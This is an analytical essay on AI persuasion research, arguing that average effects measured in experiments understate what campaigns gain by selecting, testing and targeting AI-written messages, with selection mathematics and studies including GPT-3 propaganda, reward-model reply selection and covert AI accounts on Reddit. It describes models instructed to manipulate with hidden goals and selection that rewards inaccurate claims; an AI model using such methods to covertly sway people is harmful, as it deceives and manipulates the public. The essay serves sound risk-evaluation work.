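# Human selection and amplification of AI outputs: why limits measured on a model may not limit what campaigns achieve with it

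## What evaluations of AI persuasion measure, and how the result becomes a ceiling

Research on AI persuasion measures how far text from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people think or do. Most studies are randomised experiments in which some participants read a message that a model wrote, or talk with the model, while others do neither. The researchers then compare the groups, and the main result they report is nearly always an average. Governments and AI developers run such experiments partly to judge what someone could do with a model to sway the public.

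Suppose a campaign asks a model for a hundred messages in favour of a ballot measure. An evaluator has already tested the model and found that, on average, support is 2 percentage points higher among people who read one of its messages than among comparable people who read none. But the campaign has no reason to send an average message, so it runs only the best of the hundred.

If all hundred messages work equally well, a campaign gains nothing by discarding 99 of them, and it persuades 2 people in 100. If half persuade nobody and the other half persuade 4 people in 100, the evaluator still reports the average, 2 in 100. But a campaign that can tell the two halves apart can send only messages from the better half and persuade 4 in 100 using the same model.

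An output here means a single message or article that a model produces, or its side of one conversation. An evaluation reports the effect of one exposure to an output. The largest such effect becomes a per-output ceiling when a reader takes it as the most the model can achieve.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Three experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with the University of Oxford and other universities, illustrate the method. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant received a random political issue and rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to talk with a model or to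 join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They had instructed the model to persuade the participant of a fixed stance, one of 707 balanced between left and right. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven, or about nine minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated the same statements again.

The treatment effect is the gap between the groups at the end:

effect = (average final rating after a persuasive conversation) − (average final rating in the control group)

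Random assignment lets researchers attribute that gap to the conversation. With thousands of people in each group, both contain roughly the same mix of ages, parties and moods, so little else should differ between them. Comparing each person's first and second ratings without a control group would be weaker evidence, because people who answer the same question twice drift a little regardless of what happens in between. The first rating is still useful because participants' starting views differ by much more than any conversation changes them. Adjusting for each person's starting point removes most of that variation from the estimate and narrows its margin of error.

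An effect of 10 points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in ten moved the full 100, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. These two cases could produce very different referendum results, because a referendum counts only which side each voter chooses.

### The current measurements

Across 19 models, the average condition that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved participants 9.4 points. Among the leading models of the time, effects ranged from 8.6 points for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 for the March 2025 version, with Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 in between. Single messages had smaller effects than conversations. In the version of the paper published in *Science*, reading a 200-word message moved participants 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, and a conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5.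 People read or watch most campaign material without replying, so the single-message figures are the closer match for the campaign with a hundred drafts. Instructing models to argue from facts raised the effect by as much as 27%, and extra training for persuasion raised it by as much as 51%.

Newer models have produced larger effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. In the first two experiments, the models moved participants 13.9 points compared with a chat about a non-political topic. Comparing 13.9 with the earlier 9.4 somewhat exaggerates the progress, because every model in the newer attitude experiments used the most effective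 instruction from the older study, and the debaters had chosen the ten issues they expected to argue best.

These are all effects on stated opinions, which turned out to be a poor guide to actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, models urged UK adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and an email address on a separate website. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, neither figure rules out a moderate link.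 Still, a limit on how much a model changes stated opinions does not by itself establish a limit on what it can get people to do.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares AI models with campaign advertisements in two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants and seven models. The experiments covered two American issues, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition and whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. On immigration, a conversation with a model raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points over a placebo, against 13.5 for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, where the models argued against the increase, the corresponding effects were 13.6 and 5.9 points. The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical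 fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and reweighted it to fit the new sample.

These are shares of people, the same unit as the 2 in 100 in the opening case, so they can't be compared directly with the institute's scale points. Chen and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then classified each answer as support or not. This method counts a move from neutral to mild agreement as a full conversion but misses a move from strong to mild opposition. The comparison with advertising is also per exposure. A video takes a minute of a viewer's time at most, whereas the median conversation in the first experiment had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, and it needed a participant willing to type replies.

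Google DeepMind has tested for manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked with a model that had the same goal but no such instructions. The control group read flip cards with short arguments that also favoured one side. Participants stated their beliefs before and after, and then had the chance to act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

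The results are odds ratios. Among people who began on the opposite side of a policy question, 174 of 553 card readers (31%) changed sides, so the odds of changing were 174 to 379, or 0.46. Among those who talked with the model that had a goal but no orders to manipulate, 232 of 508 (46%) changed sides, for odds of 0.84. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 1.83. With explicit orders to manipulate, the ratio for changing sides was 2.10 in public policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. In health, the model without those orders did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards.

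An odds ratio of 1 here means that the model did as well as a one-sided leaflet, not that it had no effect. The figures therefore leave out the effect of the cards themselves, and some of the gap between finance and health may exist because the cards were unusually effective in health. The study tested the model as the manipulator in a conversation and did not assess its use as a tool for producing material for influence campaigns. The paper states this limit, but readers of a safety report could easily miss it. Google included earlier results from the same project in the model card and safety-framework report it published for Gemini 3 Pro.

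### What each figure averages

| Study | Outputs pooled in the average | People | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, institute study | Conversations by 19 models, using eight strategies on 707 stances | UK adults, whatever their starting view | No persuasive conversation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debater study | Conversations by six models on ten stances | UK-based issues, paid online participants | A non-political chat with a model |
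| Hackenburg and colleagues, petition study | Conversations by several models for eight causes | UK adults, supporters and non-supporters | A non-political chat with a model |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversations by seven models with two kinds of instruction on two issues | Paid online participants | An unrelated video or a blank page |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversations by one model, reported by domain and by type of instruction | Adults in three countries, split by starting view | One-sided flip cards |

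The institute's pool of conversations is the most varied. In some, a second program picked each reply from a dozen or more candidates. In others, the model had information about the participant, and having it added less than half a point on average.

No entry in the table is the effect of a particular output. In a conversation study, the model writes a new output for each participant, and only that participant sees it. A treatment effect is a difference between groups, so nobody can measure the effect of an output that only one person saw. That person's change of mind combines the effect of the conversation with everything else that influenced their second answer. Researchers can compare batches of conversations, sorted by model, instruction or issue, but they cannot reliably identify the strong conversations within a batch. A campaign can, however, show a fixed message to thousands of people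 and measure its effect, as Chen, Kalla and Le did with their immigration video. The hundred drafts in the opening case are fixed messages, and an average over conversations does not show how much their effects differ.

Persuasive effects differ widely even between batches of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, training, instruction and personal information would persuade best, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each conversation's prediction came from a version of the statistical model that was not trained on it, which guards against selecting conversations that were persuasive by chance. The effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

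Opinion shifts were also larger among participants who initially disagreed with the stance, at 15.2 points for the average condition and 26.5 for the 500 conversations. One study of one kind of exposure therefore gives estimates from 9.4 to 26.5 points, depending on which outputs and which people are included in the average. Part of the difference between audiences arises because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. In the petition study, opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

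### From an average to a ceiling

The researchers do not present their figures as caps on what a model could do in the world, and the institute study leaves the upper limit to future work. The strongest argument for treating the figures as caps anyway is that the experimental conditions favor persuasion. Researchers tell a capable model to be persuasive, pay people to give it their attention for about ten minutes, and measure the result at once, before it can fade and before an opponent has replied. According to this argument, if the model moves people by at most X under those conditions, its use in the world cannot move them more, because there people scroll past and hear from the other side.

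Good evidence supports the premises. In the debater study, the effect on people who answered a later survey fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. When the researchers held the models to the length and speed of human messages, the effect dropped by 4.2 points, so a good part of it depends on long replies that would not fit in a text message or on a poster. AISI's own summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, notes that people may not choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

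Specialists routinely apply this kind of discount. An earlier paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), describes a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Respondents were told that a video had moved opinion on an immigration policy by 16 percentage points in a survey experiment, and were asked what share of that effect would remain a day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The worked examples beside the question ranged from 100% (16 points) down to 1% (0.16 points), so none showed a larger effect than the experiment had found.

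That is a sensible way to set up the question for one video and one viewing. The ceiling is probably sound for one exposure to a typical output, provided the outcome is the one the experiment measured. But it doesn't follow that the ceiling holds for everything the model could be used for. X is an average over many outputs and many people after a single exposure, so it limits a campaign's total effect only if the campaign sends outputs like the average one, to people like the average participant, once. A campaign doesn't have to do any of these things. The public receives the output of a human-AI system, which is the model together with the people, tests, data and distribution channels that turn its outputs into influence.

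That makes the inference invalid as it stands, though its conclusion may still be true of many campaigns. Take the survey's example of 10%. Each exposure in the field would then be worth 1.6 points, and everything the campaign does with the model would have to multiply that tenfold to get back to the laboratory's 16. Four steps might contribute to such a gain:

- Selection means that the campaign uses only some of the model's outputs, the ones that people judge or tests show to work better, so its audience never sees the average one.
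- Message testing means showing rival messages to randomly assigned groups and keeping the one that does best, which puts a measurement in place of a staff member's hunch.
- Targeting means choosing which message each person gets, or which people get a message at all, so the audience no longer resembles the evaluator's sample.
- Repetition at scale means reaching the same people again and reaching many more of them, so that the total depends on the number of exposures as well as on the effect of each.

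## Theory: how much picking the best output can add

Whether a campaign can exceed a ceiling by picking its messages depends on what the ceiling limits. Let e(x, i) be the effect on person i of reading output x once, which is the difference between their attitude afterward and the attitude they would have had without reading it. Experiments can estimate only the average of e(x, i) over many people.

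Suppose a model can write only three messages and the public consists of two people, Ana and Ben. The messages have the following effects, in points on an attitude scale.

| | Effect on Ana | Effect on Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Message 3 | 10 | −2 | 4 |

At least four numbers could be taken as this model's ceiling. The average of all six effects is 3 points. An evaluator who sampled only messages 1 and 3 would find that the better one moves people 4 points on average. Message 2, the best the model can write, moves them 5 points on average. The largest effect of any message on any one person is 10 points, for message 3 on Ana.

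| Ceiling | Definition | In the example | What can exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Average | Mean of e(x, i) over outputs and people | 3 | Selection |
| (b) High percentile | An effect that few of the sampled outputs exceed, averaged over people | 4 | Drawing more outputs |
| (c) Best output | The highest average effect of any output the model could produce | 5 | Targeting |
| (d) Largest single effect | The highest e(x, i) for any output and any person | 10 | No choice of output or audience; only repetition, social spread (people passing a message on) and reach add to the total |

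The evaluations described so far report averages over outputs and people, which makes theirs the lowest of these ceilings and the easiest to exceed.

Even a high percentile of the effects measured in a sample is not an upper limit on what a campaign can get from the model. If 99% of outputs fall below the effect an evaluator reports, a campaign that draws 100 new outputs has a 63% chance of getting at least one above it, and one that draws 300 has a 95% chance. Safety testers face the same problem with rare dangerous behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed that the highest risk among a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries, so a test on hundreds or thousands of them understates the worst case among billions.

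Targeting can beat sending everyone the single best message, because each person's own best message moves that person at least as much as the shared one does. Sending message 3 to Ana and message 2 to Ben moves them 7.5 points on average.

The largest single effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one exposure, but it is nearly useless as a safety figure. For a yes-or-no vote, it equals 100 percentage points if even one message would change one person's vote. It also doesn't limit a campaign's total effect, which can grow through repeated exposure or by reaching more persuadable people.

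### The best of N drafts

How far can selection take a campaign above the average? Let m be the average effect of a model's outputs and t the spread of effects across them, with each output's effect already averaged over people. Suppose the campaign draws N independent outputs, the effects follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the campaign somehow knows each output's true effect. Then

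expected effect of the best output = m + t · k(N)

where k(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The same k(N) works for every m and t, because changing the mean shifts all the draws equally and changing the spread stretches the gaps between them without altering their order.

For two drafts the arithmetic is short. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Two standard normal draws average 0 and lie 2/√π, or 1.13, apart on average, so k(2) is 0.56. For larger N, multiply each possible value z by the probability density of its being the maximum, and add up:

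k(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the density of one draw at z, Φ(z)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 draws all fall below z, and the factor N appears because any of the N draws could be the highest. The integral generally has no simple solution. The web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways of computing or approximating it.

In the last column of the next table, t is half of m, about the ratio that *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimated for real political advertisements.

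| Drafts (N) | k(N) | Upper bound √(2 ln N) | Best draft relative to the average, if t = m/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.28 times |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.77 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.25 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 2.62 times |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.79 | 4.22 times |

If a model's messages persuade 2 people in 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of a hundred drafts should persuade about 4.5 in 100. Most of that gain comes from the first ten drafts. The best of ten should persuade 1.77 times as many people as the average draft, and the best of a thousand only 2.62 times as many.

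The upper bound in the table explains the slowdown. For any positive number λ, e^(λ · maximum) cannot exceed the sum of e^(λ · draw) over all N draws, and the expected value of that sum is N · e^(λ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e^(λ · k(N)) is at most the expected value of e^(λ · maximum), and therefore at most N · e^(λ²/2). Taking logarithms gives k(N) ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). For large N, k(N) grows at about this rate. To double k(N), a campaign therefore has to raise N to roughly the fourth power.

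Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived the same kind of growth for a related problem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. AI developers often improve a model's answers by best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a reward model, a program that predicts which responses people would prefer, picks one. Treating the quality of the responses as independent normal draws, Aouad and colleagues proved that M pairwise comparisons cannot raise expected quality by more than the spread times √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. This limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and no selector can expect to beat the best of those. For a campaign, this means that the benefit of producing more drafts is limited by the feedback available to rank them.

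Their experiments used 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, the peak gain from best-of-N sampling followed the square root of the logarithm of M almost exactly, with an R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.992. The R² was 0.990 for a plain logarithm and 0.571 for a straight line. These results are good evidence that the gain grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The scores came from a program grading general answers, and gains in persuasion could follow a different pattern.

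### Heavier tails and near-duplicate drafts

These numbers depend on the assumption that the drafts' effects are normally distributed. Suppose half of the campaign's hundred drafts persuade nobody and the other half persuade 4 people in 100. The effects then have a mean of 2 points and a spread of 2, so the normal formula predicts that the best draft will reach 7 points. The best draft actually reaches 4, and a campaign with only ten drafts would almost certainly have one that good.

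The error can also go the other way. Suppose the effects keep the same mean and spread but have an exponential upper tail, so that very strong messages are still rare but much less so than under a bell curve. The best of N then lies 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N spreads above the mean, a sum that grows like ln N rather than √(ln N). With t at half of m, the best draft has 1.96 times the average effect for N = 10, 3.09 times for 100 and 4.24 times for 1,000. With ten drafts, this case is hard to tell from the normal one, but with a thousand the gap is large.

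*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found extremely fat tails in tests of changes to Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a few rare successes accounted for much of the benefit. (A/B testing is what companies call message testing when they apply it to products and websites.) It isn't clear how far this applies to persuasion. An argument can't win over more people than currently disagree with it, so its effect has an upper limit, but that limit is far above an average effect of 2 points.

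Near-duplicates reduce the gain, because the formula assumes independent drafts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models often converge on the same core ideas in different words. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended queries. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models on average, so switching models may not help much. If a hundred drafts amount to ten ideas, each worded ten ways with the same effect, k falls from 2.51 to 1.54, and the best draft's effect falls from 2.25 to 1.77 times the average.

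Partial similarity between drafts reduces the gain less. If the effects of any two drafts from one prompt have a correlation of c, selection can work only on the variation they don't share, and the gain becomes t · k(N) · √(1 − c). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of a hundred drafts has 1.89 times the average effect.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how serious the convergence is. They argue that much of the measured similarity arises because the responses answer the same question, though some remains after they allow for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more diverse, and a campaign can change its prompts for free. However, both papers measured the similarity of responses, and two messages that look alike can still differ in how well they persuade.

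### Choosing with a noisy test

Campaigns can only estimate the true effects of their drafts, because in message tests some groups of readers will by chance contain more easily persuaded people than others. A draft's score is its true effect plus an error with standard deviation s, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), which is larger than t, the standard deviation of the true effects.

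The campaign picks the highest score, which it can expect to lie √(t² + s²) · k(N) above the mean. Only part of that advantage is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the correction for normal effects and independent normal errors. On average, a share

r = t² / (t² + s²)

of the distance between a score and the mean comes from the true effect, and the rest comes from luck. Multiplying the winner's expected lead by r gives

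expected true effect of the winner = m + t · k(N) · √r

Consider ten drafts with an average effect of 2 points and a spread of 1. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, a group of n people produces noise of about 50/√n percentage points. (Noise in the control group moves all ten scores equally, so it cannot change which draft wins.)

| | s = t (1 point) | s = 4t (4 points) |
|---|---|---|
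| People shown each draft | 2,500 | About 160 |
| Winner's expected score | 4.18 (2.09 times the average) | 8.34 (4.17 times) |
| Winner's expected true effect | 3.09 (1.54 times) | 2.37 (1.19 times) |
| Expected true effect of the best of the ten | 3.54 (1.77 times) | 3.54 (1.77 times) |

With 2,500 people per draft, the campaign gets about 70% of the gain that perfect knowledge would bring. With 160, it gets only about a quarter, yet its winner's measured score is much higher. This is an example of the winner's curse: each score is right on average, but the highest of several is too high on average, because luck helped to make it the highest. In the smaller test, the winner would score 8.16 on average even if all ten drafts were equally good, compared with 8.34 when real differences exist. A campaign's report that its best message scored four times the average is therefore almost no evidence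 that selection achieved anything.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people tend to confuse. The winner's score can exceed the winner's own true effect, as it does by 5.97 points in the small test. It can also exceed the true effect of the best draft, here by 4.81 points. The difference, 1.17 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is the regret, which is what the campaign loses by not running the truly best draft.

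In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that raw scores were the best guide to which treatment to pick, but the best way to estimate the winner's value depended on how much the treatments differed. When the treatments were similar, it helped to choose the winner with one part of the data and estimate its value with another. A campaign that only wants the best message can therefore ignore the winner's curse, but anyone who uses the campaign's results to judge the model's influence should account for it.

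Noise also changes how many drafts are worth testing. Suppose the campaign can test its drafts on 5,000 readers in total. With two drafts, each gets 2,500 readers and selection adds 0.40 points. With ten drafts it adds 0.63, but with a hundred drafts and 50 readers each, the gain falls to 0.35. Heavy tails can reverse this pattern. Azevedo and colleagues show that when rare successes are large enough, many small tests do better than a few big ones, because even a small test can detect a very large effect.

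Records of commercial testing suggest that many apparent winners are not real. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments and estimated that about 70% of the true effects were zero. Between 18% and 25% of the results that passed the usual 5% significance test were false discoveries. For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 changes do nothing, and 35 of those pass anyway. If the tests also detect half of the 300 real effects, which is 150, then 35 of the 185 results that pass, or 19%, are false. False discoveries may be less common among political messages than among website tweaks, since the average message does persuade. But choosing among drafts helps a campaign only if some drafts persuade more than others, and those differences could still be close to zero.

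### When the judge is wrong in a consistent way

The factor √r is also the correlation between scores and true effects, so the formula covers curation and other kinds of judgement too, as long as scores and effects jointly follow a normal distribution. The gain is t · k(N) multiplied by the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true effects. A staff member whose ratings correlate at 0.3 with persuasion would choose from a hundred drafts a message with 1.38 times the average effect, compared with 2.25 times for a perfect judge. A judge whose ratings are unrelated to persuasion adds nothing, however many drafts there are.

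As long as that correlation is positive, more drafts help in this model, even though the top-rated draft becomes less likely to be the best one. Experiments with reward models show that selecting from more drafts can also lower quality. Gao and colleagues used one reward model to define true quality and smaller ones, trained to imitate it, to choose the best of up to 60,000 responses. As the number of responses, N, grew, true quality rose and then fell. It followed the curve d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N) measures the strength of selection, and α and β depend on the judge.

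Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise cannot produce that fall, because under such noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. They attribute the fall mainly to extreme responses, where the judge's rules of thumb stop working. For instance, a judge may have learned that longer answers are usually better, and then favour very long answers that are not better. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions, as N grows, the true quality of the selected response either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

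Which of these happens depends on which outputs rank highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses tasks with right and wrong answers by comparing the highest-scoring answers of each kind. Even when scores are normally distributed, more sampling can make results worse if the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, because wrong answers then take most of the very highest scores. The same could happen to a campaign that ranks drafts by clicks. If outrageous messages have the most variable click rates and persuade few people, a larger pool would put more of them at the top. Testing drafts for their effect on opinion avoids this problem, but the test results are still noisy.

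### When the ceiling holds

Under the formula, an average is a fair guide to what selection can achieve if outputs hardly differ. When t is a twentieth of m, for example, even a perfect choice among 1,000 drafts gives only 1.16 times the average. The average is also a fair guide if the drafts are rewordings of a single idea, or if whoever picks them cannot tell which ones persuade. Live conversations limit selection too, because a campaign can test only the instructions it gives the model and not each reply. In that case t is the spread between instructions, which may be smaller than the spread between individual conversations.

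An evaluator can also raise the measured limit by selecting first. If the evaluator picks the best of 100 drafts and measures it again on new people to avoid the winner's curse, a campaign has to search harder to beat the result. A perfect choice among 1,000 drafts would exceed a perfect choice among 100 by only 16% if effects are normally distributed and t is half of m. That difference depends on the tail of the distribution, and would be 37% with an exponential tail.

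Finally, a laboratory figure can still hold as a limit in the field when the effect lost outside the laboratory is larger than the gain from selection. In the earlier example, an effect of 16 points in an experiment shrank to 1.6 in the field. If 16 is the average for the model's outputs, choosing the best of 1,000 drafts would raise the field effect to about 4.2 points. Recovering the full 16 by selection alone would require a draft 18 spreads above the mean. If effects are normally distributed, that takes more than 10^70 drafts. With an exponential tail it takes about a hundred million, which a model could write, but no campaign could test them all on people.

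## Experiments in which people or programs pick the best AI outputs

The best-of-N formula depends on how much a model's drafts differ in their effects and how well a judge can tell them apart. Theory can't supply either number, but an experiment can measure the gain directly without them. In the cleanest design, a judge picks some of the outputs a model wrote for one task, and new people are randomly assigned to read either a picked output or one drawn from the full set. If the judge relied on test scores, the readers have to be new because outputs picked for high scores tend to owe part of those scores to luck (the winner's curse).

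Few experiments follow this design. Most either have no group that saw unselected outputs, or score the winners on the data that chose them.

### Three drafts from GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with a model that is now very old. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, they surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They took six English-language articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert propaganda campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and wrote a one-sentence thesis for each, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

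The researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point, plus three propaganda articles on other topics as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all, and the researchers discarded drafts only for being too short or too long. For a second batch, they edited the prompt as a fluent English speaker might, replacing the excerpt with their own clean thesis sentence and improving the example articles, since the original propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors.

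Each respondent read articles on two of the six topics and then rated their agreement with those two theses. Their answers on the other four topics served as the control.

| What people read | Share agreeing with the thesis | Rise over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, the 16 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
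| GPT-3 with edited prompts, all articles | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

The row with 16 articles shows curation in the strict sense. Someone read every article, checked whether its title or body made the claim, and rejected two. Removing them raised the average by 2.1 points. To lower the average that much, the two must have scored about 19 points below the others on their topics, so they probably persuaded hardly anyone. This check requires a careful reader but no audience data. Repeating it would bring no further gain, because the articles that fail it are already gone.

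The bottom row is 9.2 points above unedited, uncurated GPT-3. Editing the prompts accounts for 2.9 of those points and selection for the other 6.3. The "best performing" article on each topic is the one with the highest agreement in the survey, not one that a person picked, so the study used the same answers to select the articles and to score them. In a policy brief on the study, Goldstein and colleagues say that they simulated the cooperation between human and machine.

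Stafford, in a newsletter review also titled *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, dismisses this result because discarding the low scorers from any varied set of outputs has to raise the average. The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't establish how much of the rise is real, which a rough calculation can show.

Respondents read two articles each, for a total of 16,442 readings of 42 different articles. If the readers were spread evenly, each article had about 390 of them and a sampling error of 2.5 points. The highest-scoring of three equally persuasive articles would then beat their average by 0.85 × 2.5, or 2.1 points, by chance. Averaged over six topics, that figure would typically vary by only half a point, so chance can't explain the whole 6.3-point gain. Under the normal formula, a gain of 6.3 points implies that the true effects of articles on the same topic have a spread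 of about 7 points, and that about 5.6 points of the gain would remain in a retest on new readers. With half as many readers per article, the estimate of the remaining gain would be 4.9 points.

So the winners would probably still have beaten the original propaganda, at least on these topics. The comparison slightly favors GPT-3, because it uses the best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic but only one human-written article. Six topics is also a small sample, and another six might have produced a gain anywhere from about 3 to 9 points.

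The spread of 7 points is about a third of the average effect of 22, whereas among political advertisements the spread is half the average effect. With a ratio of one third, the best of a hundred drafts would have 1.8 times the average effect, compared with 2.25 times for a ratio of one half. This gain also assumes that the judge is as accurate as a survey with hundreds of readers per draft. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could choose the drafts themselves or crowdsource the choice. But a person whose ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects would gain less than 2 points by choosing from three drafts.

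Stafford raises another objection that is harder to quantify. Participants read an article claiming X and were then asked whether they agreed that X. Someone with no stake in the matter might say yes because they had just been told so. If many did, selecting articles by how many readers agreed would favour those that state the thesis most bluntly, and some of the gain would disappear once people had to apply the belief to anything else.

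### A program that chooses every reply

A campaign can use a program to predict which reply will work best in a live conversation, where it can't test each reply on an audience first. In the institute study, Hackenburg and colleagues built such a program, called a reward model, from GPT-4o. They trained it on 56,283 earlier persuasive conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the experiments that followed, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. A typical seven-turn conversation therefore involved at least 84 candidates.

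Other randomly chosen participants talked with the same models without the reward model. The training conversations came from an earlier experiment, so the winner's curse can't inflate this comparison. This comparison is the closest to a direct, large-scale test of selection.

Selecting outputs with a reward model helped weaker models much more than strong ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 for two open Llama models, an improvement of almost a third. The smaller model, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, selection made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next. The combined estimate for the commercial models is a gain of 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%.

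Choosing from 20 candidates instead of 12 should raise the gain by only about 15%, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between those two experiments. The researchers suggest that commercial models gained so little because they write more consistent replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. But the judge may simply have been poor, because it was trained on conversations with one person each, and one person's change of mind is mostly noise. A better judge might produce a larger gain from the same candidates.

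The candidates at each turn also all came from the same instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call their result a likely lower bound, and their own data on instructions support this. Telling a model to argue from facts and evidence beat simply telling it to be persuasive by 2.29 points on average. The next-best of the eight strategies beat that basic instruction by 1.37 points, and some did worse than it. One of these was deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out the person's views. For a campaign with a commercial model, finding the right instruction therefore increased persuasion more than three times as much as picking the best reply at every turn.

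On the open models, the reward model raised the number of checkable factual claims by about one per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found a link between persuasion and the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. A campaign could rank its drafts by counting claims at almost no cost, and it would have little reason to care whether the claims were true. Whether this would work is less certain than the 89% suggests, because that figure compares whole groups of persuaders, and the drafts a model writes from a single instruction may differ much less in how many claims they contain.

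### AI judges, crowds and training on winners

The most striking results for machine selection come from a field experiment that did not isolate the effect of selection. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports a University of Zurich study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers replied to posts through accounts that did not disclose their use of AI. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies. Another model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner.

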